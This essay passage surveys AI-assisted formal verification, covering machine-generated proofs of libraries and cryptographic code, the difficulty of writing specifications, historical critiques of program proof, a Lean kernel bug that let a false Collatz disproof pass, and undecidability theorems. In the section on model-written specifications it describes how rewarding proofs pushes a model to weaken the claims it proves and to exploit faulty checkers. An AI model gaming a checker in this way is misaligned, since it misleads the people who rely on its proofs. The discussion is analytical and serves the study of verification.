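The proofs are about compiled RISC-V machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted, as in the later seL4 proofs. The proof assistant Rocq checked them. The reported 180 million lines come to about 750,000 for each entry point, whereas all of seL4's proofs together run to well over a million lines. Line count is a poor measure of the proofs' depth, because machine code takes many small steps to do anything and Claude had no reason to keep the proofs short.

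Attempted proofs revealed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One counter could fall below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. A fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely test such cases because they need small inputs to run quickly. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Claude repaired faults it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

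The guarantees are narrow, as Anthropic stressed. They cover single-threaded, statically linked programs (ones with all their library code built in) in a model of Linux. Most phones and computers have other kinds of processor, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the proofs don't carry over automatically. Not crashing is also much weaker than functional correctness, since a decompressor that always returned an empty file would pass. Still, it is the property that matters most against many attacks, and before 2026 nobody had proved it at this level for anything like 123 libraries written by other people without proof in mind.

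### Half a day for Signal

Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool by Chuyue Sun and her colleagues verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, work that had previously taken three specialists five months.

The story is almost certainly about *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), because these figures match it so closely. The paper describes CryptoProver, a tool that verified curve25519-dalek in 11.4 hours for $466.99. This Rust library implements the elliptic-curve arithmetic that Signal uses. Signal's protocol also determines how two phones agree on keys and keep replacing them during a conversation, which a proof about the arithmetic doesn't cover.

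The comparison with five months also needs some care, because people gave CryptoProver the contracts for the library's public functions, which state what each function requires and returns. The tool wrote the internal specifications and the proofs, but it did not have to decide what the library should do. It may also have copied from earlier work, since people had already verified this library. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, showed a public page for a Verus proof of it in April, four months before CryptoProver's result. The researchers ran the tool in a sandbox with fresh sessions so that it couldn't look up the earlier proof, but the underlying model could still have seen that proof in training. CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 for which nobody had written a proof, and this is better evidence that it doesn't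 depend on copying.

In both cases the program was unchanged, which rules out making the code easier to prove by altering it. The proofs cover functional correctness but not timing, so the code could still leak a secret key through its running time. De Moura uses that kind of leak as his example of a flaw that tests miss and proof catches, but proof catches it only if someone includes timing in the specification.

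### What a proof costs now

Other projects report savings of a similar size. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof for CertiRocq, a verified compiler. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof.

| Work | Earlier effort by people | Effort with a model |
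|---|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek, functional correctness | 3 people, 5 months | 11.4 hours, $467 |
| A proof for the CertiRocq compiler | several months for a comparable proof | about 96 hours |
| FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, freedom from run-time errors | about 6 weeks | about 6 hours of supervision |
| Prime Number Theorem in Lean | over a year, dozens of people | 3 weeks, one mathematician |

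Some of these proofs are not of the strong kind. For FrodoKEM and all the other post-quantum schemes in the SPARK collection, the agents proved only the absence of run-time errors, as Airbus did with Astrée. Tests were used to check whether the code computes the right function. The ratio of six weeks to six hours is about 40 to 1, which the researchers lower to 20 to 1 when they count their own reviewing and preparation.

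*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a stronger result. Agents proved roughly 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code in 125,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. Verifying seL4 cost $362 per line, although a kernel is much harder to specify than a cipher. Most of the proofs came from Claude Opus 4.6, which was no longer Anthropic's best model when the paper appeared.

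Models also help prove that a cipher is secure, which is separate from proving that its code is correct. A cryptographer usually divides a security proof into a chain of small changes and proves a lemma about each. In *ShannonProver* (2026), agents proved all the lemmas for the widely used combination ChaCha20-Poly1305 for about $420. An expert still has to choose the chain, but a failed attempt can help, because it often shows that a lemma lacks an invariant or that the chain should be divided differently. Each attempt costs a few hundred dollars and takes at most a day, so the expert can revise the chain and run everything again, a process rather like the trial and adjustment that proof was supposed to replace.

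Benchmark results are less impressive, but also older. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, tested off-the-shelf models on more than 12,000 formal specifications, each requiring a program with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These results seem to count against de Moura's argument that Lean suits AI best because it returns detailed feedback after every step, while the automatic solvers behind Dafny and Verus report little more than success or failure. In 2025, models seem to have benefited more from solvers doing part of the proof than from Lean's feedback. However, the three languages had different sets of problems, and the Aeneas project shows that newer models cope well with Lean. Such scores are also hard to interpret when a tool is given part of the solution. For the larger test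 programs in the KVerus experiments, the researchers deleted the proofs of the target functions but kept the shared lemmas, which already contained some of the reasoning.

Work in mathematics suggests how much machines can prove when nobody disputes what to prove. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem fits on one line, and a mathematician can check in a minute that the Lean version means the same thing, but software rarely has a specification that is so short and easy to check.

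### Was cost the only barrier?

De Moura writes that "the obstacle has always been cost". Cost is certainly a large part of the obstacle, and models have reduced the work of repairing proofs as well as writing them. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Ochem describes some memory operations he had proved in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the newest prover could no longer complete the proof because its search methods had changed. Ochem, who works for AdaCore, a seller of SPARK tools, expected the repair to take several days and kept putting it off until he gave it to an AI agent. For a program that changes often, easier repairs may matter as much as an easier first proof.

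But *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists two obstacles besides cost. Verification tools don't exist for many kinds of software, and people may not adopt verified code even when it is available. The slow spread of seL4 supports the concern about adoption.

Work on Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates the first point. Solidity has no formal specification apart from its own compiler. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from the investment firm Paradigm, describes an attempt to write one in Lean so that AI could build a compiler proved to meet it. Paradigm expects that the specification still differs from real Solidity in many places, and it runs a contest that awards points for finding the differences. An agent then corrects the specification. The compiler is therefore proved against a specification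 that is itself still going through ordinary debugging. Its output is also almost three times as large as the standard compiler's.

A consultant at the software company Tweag (2026) tried the purest form of Kleppmann's idea, writing only specifications and leaving all the code to a model. He found the machine-written proofs very promising but was not convinced that this is a good or efficient way to program. He notes that it was one small experiment. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson's company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Wilson also objects that a proof does not protect against failing hardware or mistakes by users. Antithesis sells testing, so he would be expected to favour it, but Hoare had reached much the same view by 2009.

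### When a model writes the specification

Kleppmann predicted that writing the specification would become the hard part, and he considered this progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof by hand. De Moura agrees, and as a shortcut he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. The model then proves that the two always give the same result. This works well for a compression library or a sorting routine, but it helps less when it's unclear what the program should do.

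An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a good specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs, each of which violated a rule the program was meant to follow. The model found 8 when it had only the source code and argued informally for its correctness, and all 21 when the researchers also gave it the violated rule. This somewhat exaggerates the value of specifications, because knowing which rule a program breaks is a strong hint about where to look. Models are also getting better at guessing the rules. With ordinary code review and no hints, Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may account for part of the improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model could recall.

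In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026) of the company Runtime Verification argue against also letting the model write the specification without review. They say that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match the program or that the theorem is what anyone wanted.

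Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. Researchers asked Claude to write a specification of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned something close to the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Specifications written by leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

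A false mathematical claim can get a valid proof if a model mistranslates it into Lean. In one example, researchers asked a model to translate the false statement "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so Lean would accept a proof of the theorem. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having a second model review the first model's work helps only partly. In a study of specifications for Verus, the reviewing models missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

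The loop makes this worse if the model controls the specification. Rewarding a model for successful proofs creates an incentive to weaken the statement, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the weaker statement. The mathematical argument for trusting a proof from an unreliable author assumes a fixed claim, so it fails when the author can choose the claim.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs and now run the verification company Proofcraft, have similarly warned, in Inc. Russia's paraphrase, that developers who automate their specifications with AI may get a false sense of security. Yet the CryptoProver paper names AI-assisted writing of requirements as a way to reduce "the last major human task". CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic's system rebuilt part of a fusion reactor's control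 software in four hours from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. Neither a paper nor a prompt is a formal specification, so presumably the system had to supply much of the precise content itself.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in it. Anthropic sells the model, and Harmonic and a newer company called &Truth, which has raised $70 million, promise to automate verification. Runtime Verification and Proofcraft sell expertise that full automation would make less valuable. That interest is a reason to doubt their warning, but the benchmarks and the admissions of people who build such systems support it. For example, Anthropic's researchers and their partners used Lean to prove properties of FlashProve, a protocol for showing which language model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*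 (2026) reports that they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same thing, which someone has to check by hand.

Unreviewed specifications can still help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a language model formalise part of the company's software and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that these bugs are real. A programmer can confirm a reported bug in the code, however poor the formal model that led to it, but a report that there are no bugs depends entirely on the formal model and the specification. To connect the formal model to the code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model, ideally with a proof that the rules are right. It takes less work to run the formal model and the program on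 the same generated inputs and compare the results, but this catches only some translation errors, and only on the inputs tested.

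## What does a correctness proof leave unproved?

A system can fail even if every step of its correctness proof is right. Its specification may omit something that people want, or the machine and its surroundings may behave differently from the model in the proof. The trusted base may also contain an error, in which case a checker can accept a proof of something false.

### Sorting a list into nothing

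Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists of numbers and specifies that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. The following program meets this specification.

```
output := []
```

If the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that no two numbers in the output be in the wrong order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this postcondition for every input, because an empty list contains no numbers. Hoare's rule for assignment proves this in one step.

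The specification also needs to require that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that each number occurs equally often in both. If the two lists only had to contain the same numbers, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. With the count, the only correct result is [1, 3, 3]. When a program sorts records, such as a shop's orders by customer name, these conditions still let it shuffle each customer's orders. If those orders need to stay in date order, the specification has to require that too.

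No proof that the program meets the original specification could have revealed the omission, because such a proof only compares the program with the specification, and the requirement to keep the numbers was in neither. The proof succeeds both for the program that returns nothing and for a real sorting program, so the programmer gets no warning. A single run on [3, 1, 3] would expose the mistake. So would an attempt to prove that the output is as long as the input, but someone has to think of checking the length.

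Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives a similar example. The specification for a program that factors a number C asks for two numbers A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, a program proved correct may answer 1 and 14. If its author then forbids the number 1, the program may answer −1 and −14. Smith also imagines ordering a refrigerator by contract, with clauses about its temperature, power use, price and volume. The contract would allow a refrigerator that hurls objects across the kitchen when someone opens the door. Yet a good refrigerator would break the temperature clause if its owner put a running toaster inside.

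De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made the general point in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. Maurer answered them the same year, as Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) recall in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. He divided a correctness argument into a formal part and an informal part, which correspond to verification and validation, and said that neither is valid without the other. He thereby conceded the objection but confined the informal step to the specification.

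De Millo and his co-authors argued that comparing a program with a specification is useful only if the two have independent origins. In real projects, people change each to fit the other until they agree. The seL4 group also did this, making 500 changes to its specifications. But the group later proved that the abstract specification protects data from unauthorised changes, which tested the specification against a separate requirement. When a language model writes both the program and the specification, someone has to supply such a requirement from outside.

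Even mathematicians can disagree about whether a formal statement means what they intended. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof in Lean. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* ("A Brazilian behind the scenes of a revolution in mathematics"), mathematicians still dispute whether the proof answers the original question, although Lean accepts its logic.

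### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Writing for a conference on accidental nuclear war, Smith asked whether a correctness proof could have prevented the alarm.

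He thought not, because designers write both the specification and the program in terms of a model of the part of the world that concerns them. The model has to leave out almost everything else, or they could never design anything. The designers at Thule had not considered radar reflections from the moon, so there is no reason to expect that a specification would have mentioned them. The program could have matched the specification perfectly while the model was wrong.

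Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof shows only that two descriptions are compatible. Simulations have the same weakness, since programmers build the simulated world from the same model. Smith had seen a tractor only halfway through a traffic light when the cross traffic got a green light, because the system's model was built for faster vehicles. People discover such errors by using a system in its real surroundings, so he regarded proof as at best an addition to that experience.

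The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepted much of this but thought it affected some models much more than others. Models of computers are unusually good because people built the machines and know how they carry out instructions. Models of users and surroundings are much worse. A good model of a user might need to include what she believes about the program, what she wants from it, and whether she can use a mouse quickly. Barwise noted that many of the "bugs" in widely used programs come from situations that nobody anticipated.

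This weakens a proof more when the environment model has to cover more of the world. Engineers can check the model for a lift controller by timing the motor and testing the door sensor, but a safety proof for an advanced AI system would need a much broader model.

### Are programs mathematical objects at all?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that better models would not solve the problem. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, he wrote, but a program causes things to happen in a physical machine, and we know what physical things will do only from experience, never with certainty. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

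Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters. One of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field as seeking an absolute guarantee. Bevier and two colleagues, whose letter Barwise summarises, argued that circuits differ very little from their mathematical descriptions at the level of logic gates, and that anyone who denies such descriptions are useful would have to give up physics too. Barwise treated verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a bridge also holds only as far as the bridge resembles the engineer's equations, but engineers still find it useful.

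Whether anyone held the view Fetzer attacked depends partly on how one reads Hoare. Fetzer and Barwise both cited Hoare's 1969 claim that everything a program will do follows, in principle, from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote to Barwise that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words don't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

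Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation. Any program running on real hardware meets a specification that is always true, and the proof needs only one inference. This refutes the claim that nobody can verify a physical program against any specification. But a specification that every program meets is useless, and once a specification excludes something, the proof depends on the hardware again.

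Hardware does not always behave as a proof assumes. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can change data in memory it has no access to by repeatedly reading nearby rows of the memory chip, which disturbs the charge in neighbouring cells. On such a chip, a proof that a kernel keeps programs out of each other's memory depends on a false assumption. The proof still rules out break-ins through errors in the kernel's code, and engineers can test the chip separately. Paulson (2025) takes much the same view in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. For example, a proof about a security system usually assumes that nobody can break the encryption, and people need to deal with every such assumption, though not necessarily by another proof.

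### Parnas and missile defence

In 1985 David Parnas, who had spent years promoting precise specifications, resigned from a panel advising the American government on its Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust its software. The designers could not know what the missiles and decoys would look like, because an enemy would choose them. The computers would have to keep working together while the attack unpredictably destroyed some of them. No realistic test was possible, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

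He thought proof could not fill the gap, because no one had techniques for proving large programs correct when their hardware might fail in unknown ways. And since nobody could state the requirements, he did not know what a proof would mean. Smith wrote in the same year that the software would need an estimated ten million lines or more, when the best verification work had reached a few hundred.

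The panel that Parnas had left answered that the software was feasible if designers divided the shield into loosely coordinated parts, because they could then infer the behaviour of the whole from tests of the parts. Loose coordination reduces the ways a failure can spread, but each part still has to distinguish warheads from decoys. The United States never built the shield in that form, so the dispute had no practical test.

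Researchers can now verify far larger programs than in 1985, and proof has also worked against intelligent opponents. The HACMS researchers proved that their quadcopter discards every unauthenticated message, whatever an attacker sends, so they did not need to predict the attacks. Missile defence doesn't allow a rule of this kind, because the right response depends on what an object is and not only on the signal it returns. Parnas's objection to the requirements therefore still stands, and it applies to other recognition tasks, such as spotting a pedestrian in a camera image.

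### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues' paper is better known for a broader argument, that a proof alone is not enough to give mathematicians confidence in a theorem. Colleagues first check the proof for mistakes. If it survives, others restate it, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and confidence in the theorem grows with each use. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group published contradictory results about the same object, and neither could find the error in the other's long calculation.

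De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs could never go through this process, because they are so long, shallow and dull that no one would want to read them or explain them to a friend. People would have to believe them blindly or not at all. They did not expect automation to help, because they thought any real program was large enough to contain mistakes, so an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for one. They also feared that people would remove safeguards from programs they believed correct. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, had already left out provisions for handling errors, since errors "should not occur" in verified programs.

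Leslie Lamport, who later devised TLA+, praised some of the paper's observations in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979). But he has complained that the paper contrasted sensible engineering without any verification with an unrealistic idea of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification held.

Maurer compared a verifier to a compiler, which people have learned to trust even though nobody reads the machine code it produces. Thirty years later, Asperti and colleagues could point to computer-checked proofs of several major theorems, including the four-colour theorem. They also noted that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to stack spheres and still could not check all of it. Hales turned to a computer to do the checking that the social process of refereeing had not completed, and the project that formalised his proof finished in 2014.

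The prediction about "VERIFIED" was wrong, as seL4 and CompCert show. De Millo and colleagues had a better argument that programs change too often for proofs to keep up. They saw no reason why a modified program should be easier to verify than the original. The seL4 group found that it often is, though one small optimisation still took a person-year of proof work.

Mathematicians now have to decide what to do with proofs that no one could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean. Shortly before, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* ("If the question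 is how we can know that a mathematical solution is correct"), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the file compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

Dozens of people compiled the file and got the same result, and several independent checkers accepted it. The statement was a single line from Lean's shared mathematical library, which Alpöge had not written. This is the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues valued, but the community examined the statement and the checkers instead of reading the argument. The process depends on the statement being that short. The abstract specification of seL4 is thousands of lines long, and far fewer people have a reason to study it.

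### Where the bugs were

Two studies looked for bugs in proved software that other people had built. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, describes Csmith, the program used in the compiler tests in which CompCert did so well. Csmith generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran every compiled version and compared the results. If one differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version was probably at fault. This method doesn't need a specification of C, but it misses any error that all the compilers share. Csmith also left out several parts of the language at the time, including floating-point numbers and recursion.

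Some of the faults in CompCert were in its front end, which translated C into the simpler language where the proof began. Another was in the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limits of a field that holds only numbers between −32,768 and 32,767. The proof therefore did not rule out an instruction that used this field to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, and CompCert sometimes produced such an instruction. The assembler, the unproved program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected it, so no wrong program ran. Random tests found no errors in the proved passes. This is strong evidence for proof, although such tests cannot show that no errors remain.

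*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three research systems that store data on several machines: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Code review and testing found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. In one case, this layer treated a file of saved data that it failed to open as a missing file, so the server could lose the data. Three bugs were in the specifications and two in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the prover had crashed.

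Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the proved protocols, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Most of the bugs they did find came from a false assumption about something outside the proved code, such as the disk, the network or the operating system. Testers can therefore test the protocol less and concentrate on full disks, lost messages and failed calls to the operating system.

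### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the proof. It was wrong, and Lean had accepted it because of a fault in its kernel.

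Leonardo de Moura explained the cause of the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean checks proofs by checking types. Every expression has a type, a theorem is a type, and an expression of that type is a proof of the theorem. The kernel must check every expression, because an ill-formed one can make anything provable.

In Lean, a type's definition can refer to the type itself inside another type. A tree, for instance, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type that replaces the inner one, here the list of trees. Some types also have a parameter that none of their data uses. When the kernel built the auxiliary type, it dropped any unused parameter along with the expression supplied for it, so it never checked that expression. An ill-formed expression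 could therefore get through and lead to a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

An honest mistake was unlikely to trigger the bug, because Lean's front end normally checks these expressions before the kernel receives the definition. The proof bypassed this check with a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura described the fault as an error in the kernel's code, not in the logic behind Lean.

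Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. Lean has expressions that extract one component from a structured value, such as the first half of a pair. Nanoda did not check that the type named in such an expression matched the type of the value. The Collatz proof passed both checkers because it extracted a component from a value of an unrelated type, in the place that Lean's kernel did not check.

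Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before the report about Lean, so the proof passed only the older version of nanoda. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of "False" and reported the problem. The Lean developers had a fix an hour later. The corrected kernel checks the supplied expressions even when the parameter is unused, and Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* now tries the same trick on many checkers.

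De Moura concluded that independent checkers still help, since fooling two of them took two separate bugs, but that people need current versions of both. The checkers also have to be independently designed. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because this part of its design was copied from the kernel.

Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another. That helps against accidental errors, but the Collatz proof didn't need the same bug in both checkers. Proofs from an unreliable AI can be trusted only if the checker is sound, and every attempt against a faulty checker is another chance to find the fault. Models have become good at finding such faults. According to Lean's release notes, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different bug in the kernel less than a week before Gopinathan's report. Machine Logic's *Why is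 it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, which the seL4 group used for its proofs.

A false proof can also pass checking without any fault in the kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a tiny nonsensical proof of that theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof exploited an error in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text.

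## Does computability theory show that the program must fail?

Accurate models and sound checkers would deal with many of the failures described so far, but they would not remove an objection that Edmonds and Bryson raised in 2004. They proved that no mechanical method can turn every specification into a program, or decide for every program and specification whether the two match. They concluded that trying to mechanise programming formally is "doomed to fail except in the simplest of cases". The theorems are correct, but this conclusion goes well beyond them.

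### Two problems and a paradox

The programming problem is to find a procedure that takes any formal specification and returns a program that meets it, provided such a program exists. The checking problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any specification and decides whether the program meets it. Each procedure must run on a computer and always finish with the right answer. Checking sounds easier because the program is already written.

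Both theorems rest on the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program stops or runs forever. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle this, because a program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem.

If someone had a program H that solved the halting problem, they could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H predicts that the program halts, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it runs forever, D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare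 H to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails on an author who looks up the prediction for his own book and does the reverse.

### A table that exists but that no procedure can find

Edmonds and Bryson use limited versions of the halting problem. Number all programs 1, 2, 3, ..., and let the inputs be numbers too. The limited halting problem for n is to decide whether each of the first n programs halts on each of the first n inputs. For n = 2, the answers fit in a table with four entries, each 1 for "halts" or 0 for "runs forever". There are 16 ways to fill in this table, and one of them is right. A program that stores the right table and looks up the answer therefore exists, even if nobody knows which of the 16 it is. The same is true for every n, although for n = 10 there are already about 10³⁰ possible tables.

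Each limited problem also has a formal specification. A computer can check whether program x halts on input y within t steps by running it for t steps. A 1931 result by Kurt Gödel implies that a language that can express basic arithmetic can also express any condition a computer can check in this way. The specification for n then requires the answer 1 exactly when, for some number t, program x halts on input y within t steps. Writing out this specification for any given n is mechanical.

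Suppose that a procedure T solved the programming problem, and that someone wants to know whether program 70 halts on input 12. They take the larger of the two numbers, write the specification for n = 70 and give it to T. T returns a program that correctly determines whether each of the first 70 programs halts on each of the first 70 inputs, so running it on program 70 and input 12 gives the answer. The method works for any program and any input, so T would solve the halting problem. T therefore cannot exist, even though every specification in the argument has a program that meets it.

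The proof about checking uses the same tables. Suppose that a procedure C solved the checking problem. A computer could generate every possible 70-by-70 table and use C to compare each one with the specification for n = 70. One of them must pass, and it contains the answer. No real computer could go through all 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ tables, but the argument only requires the search to finish eventually. C would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either.

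### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Such questions are called undecidable. The theorem does not apply to properties that every program has, such as meeting Ladkin's always-true specification, or to properties of a program's text. As an example of a textual property, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a machine description having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

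A procedure that could tell whether any given program returns 0 for every input would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program M halts on an input i, we could write a second program that runs M on i, ignores the result, and then returns 0. The second program returns 0 for every input if M halts on i, and never returns anything if M runs forever. Applying the procedure to the second program would therefore show whether M halts on i. The proof for other properties is much the same.

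### Agents that only pass tokens

To show that such results matter even for very simple software, Edmonds and Bryson defined a class of multi-agent systems called GASP (Giving Agent System with Plans). Each agent has a fixed list of plans and a store that holds a whole number of tokens. At every time step, each store gains one token and each agent carries out its current plan. The agent gives away a certain number of tokens, one at a time, as long as it has any left. It then tests whether a particular agent's store is empty, and the result determines its plan for the next step.

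GASP systems can compute anything that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and as far as anyone knows, it can compute anything that any computer can. Mathematicians already knew of an equally powerful machine that has only a few registers, each holding a number, and two kinds of instruction. One kind adds 1 to a register. The other subtracts 1 from a register unless it is already zero, and jumps to another instruction if the result is zero.

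Edmonds and Bryson represent each register by an agent and each instruction by a plan, and they add an agent that collects discarded tokens. Every store automatically gains a token at each step, so an agent's store goes up by 1 if the agent gives nothing away, stays the same if it discards one token, and goes down by 1 if it discards two.

Suppose that agent A holds 2 tokens, agent B holds 1, and the system should move A's tokens to B. Three plans are enough:

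| Plan | Agent A | Agent B | Next plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | discards 1 (no change) | discards none (up by 1) | 2 |
| 2 | discards 2 (down by 1) | discards 1 (no change) | 3 if A is at zero, otherwise 1 |
| 3 | discards 1 (no change) | discards 1 (no change) | 3 |

The stores then change as follows:

| Step | Plan | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
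| 2 | 2 | 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 |

After step 4, A is at zero, so both agents switch to plan 3 and B stays at 3. No token travels directly from A to B. A discards an extra one, and B keeps one that it would otherwise have discarded. Both agents test A's store in plan 2, which keeps them on the same plan. (The appendix to the paper has each agent test its own store here. This must be a misprint, because the agents would then fall out of step.)

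With more agents and plans, a GASP system can multiply, look for prime numbers or run any other program. So Rice's theorem applies, and no procedure can decide for every GASP system whether it computes a given function. Edmonds and Bryson apply the theorem too broadly when they extend it to any group that contains some of these systems but not all of them. For example, a procedure can pick out the systems with exactly five agents, because the number of agents can be read from a system's description.

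### Proving one system at a time

These theorems do not rule out a proof about a particular program. The token-passing system belongs to a class that no procedure can handle in general, but a short argument shows that it works for any numbers. Plan 1 followed by plan 2 lowers A by 1 and raises B by 1, so the sum of the two stores is the same after each round. When A reaches zero, B holds the whole sum. Like the proof for the division program, this argument uses an invariant, here the sum, and a decreasing quantity, here A.

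The attempt at a proof also exposes a flaw. If A starts at zero, plan 1 adds a token to B before either agent tests A, so B ends up one too high. The proof therefore needs the precondition that A starts with at least one token.

Turing's theorem does not rule out a procedure that may answer "unknown" either. Tools that try to prove that programs terminate work this way, and they have succeeded on software such as Windows device drivers. The theorem implies only that any such tool must sometimes fail to answer.

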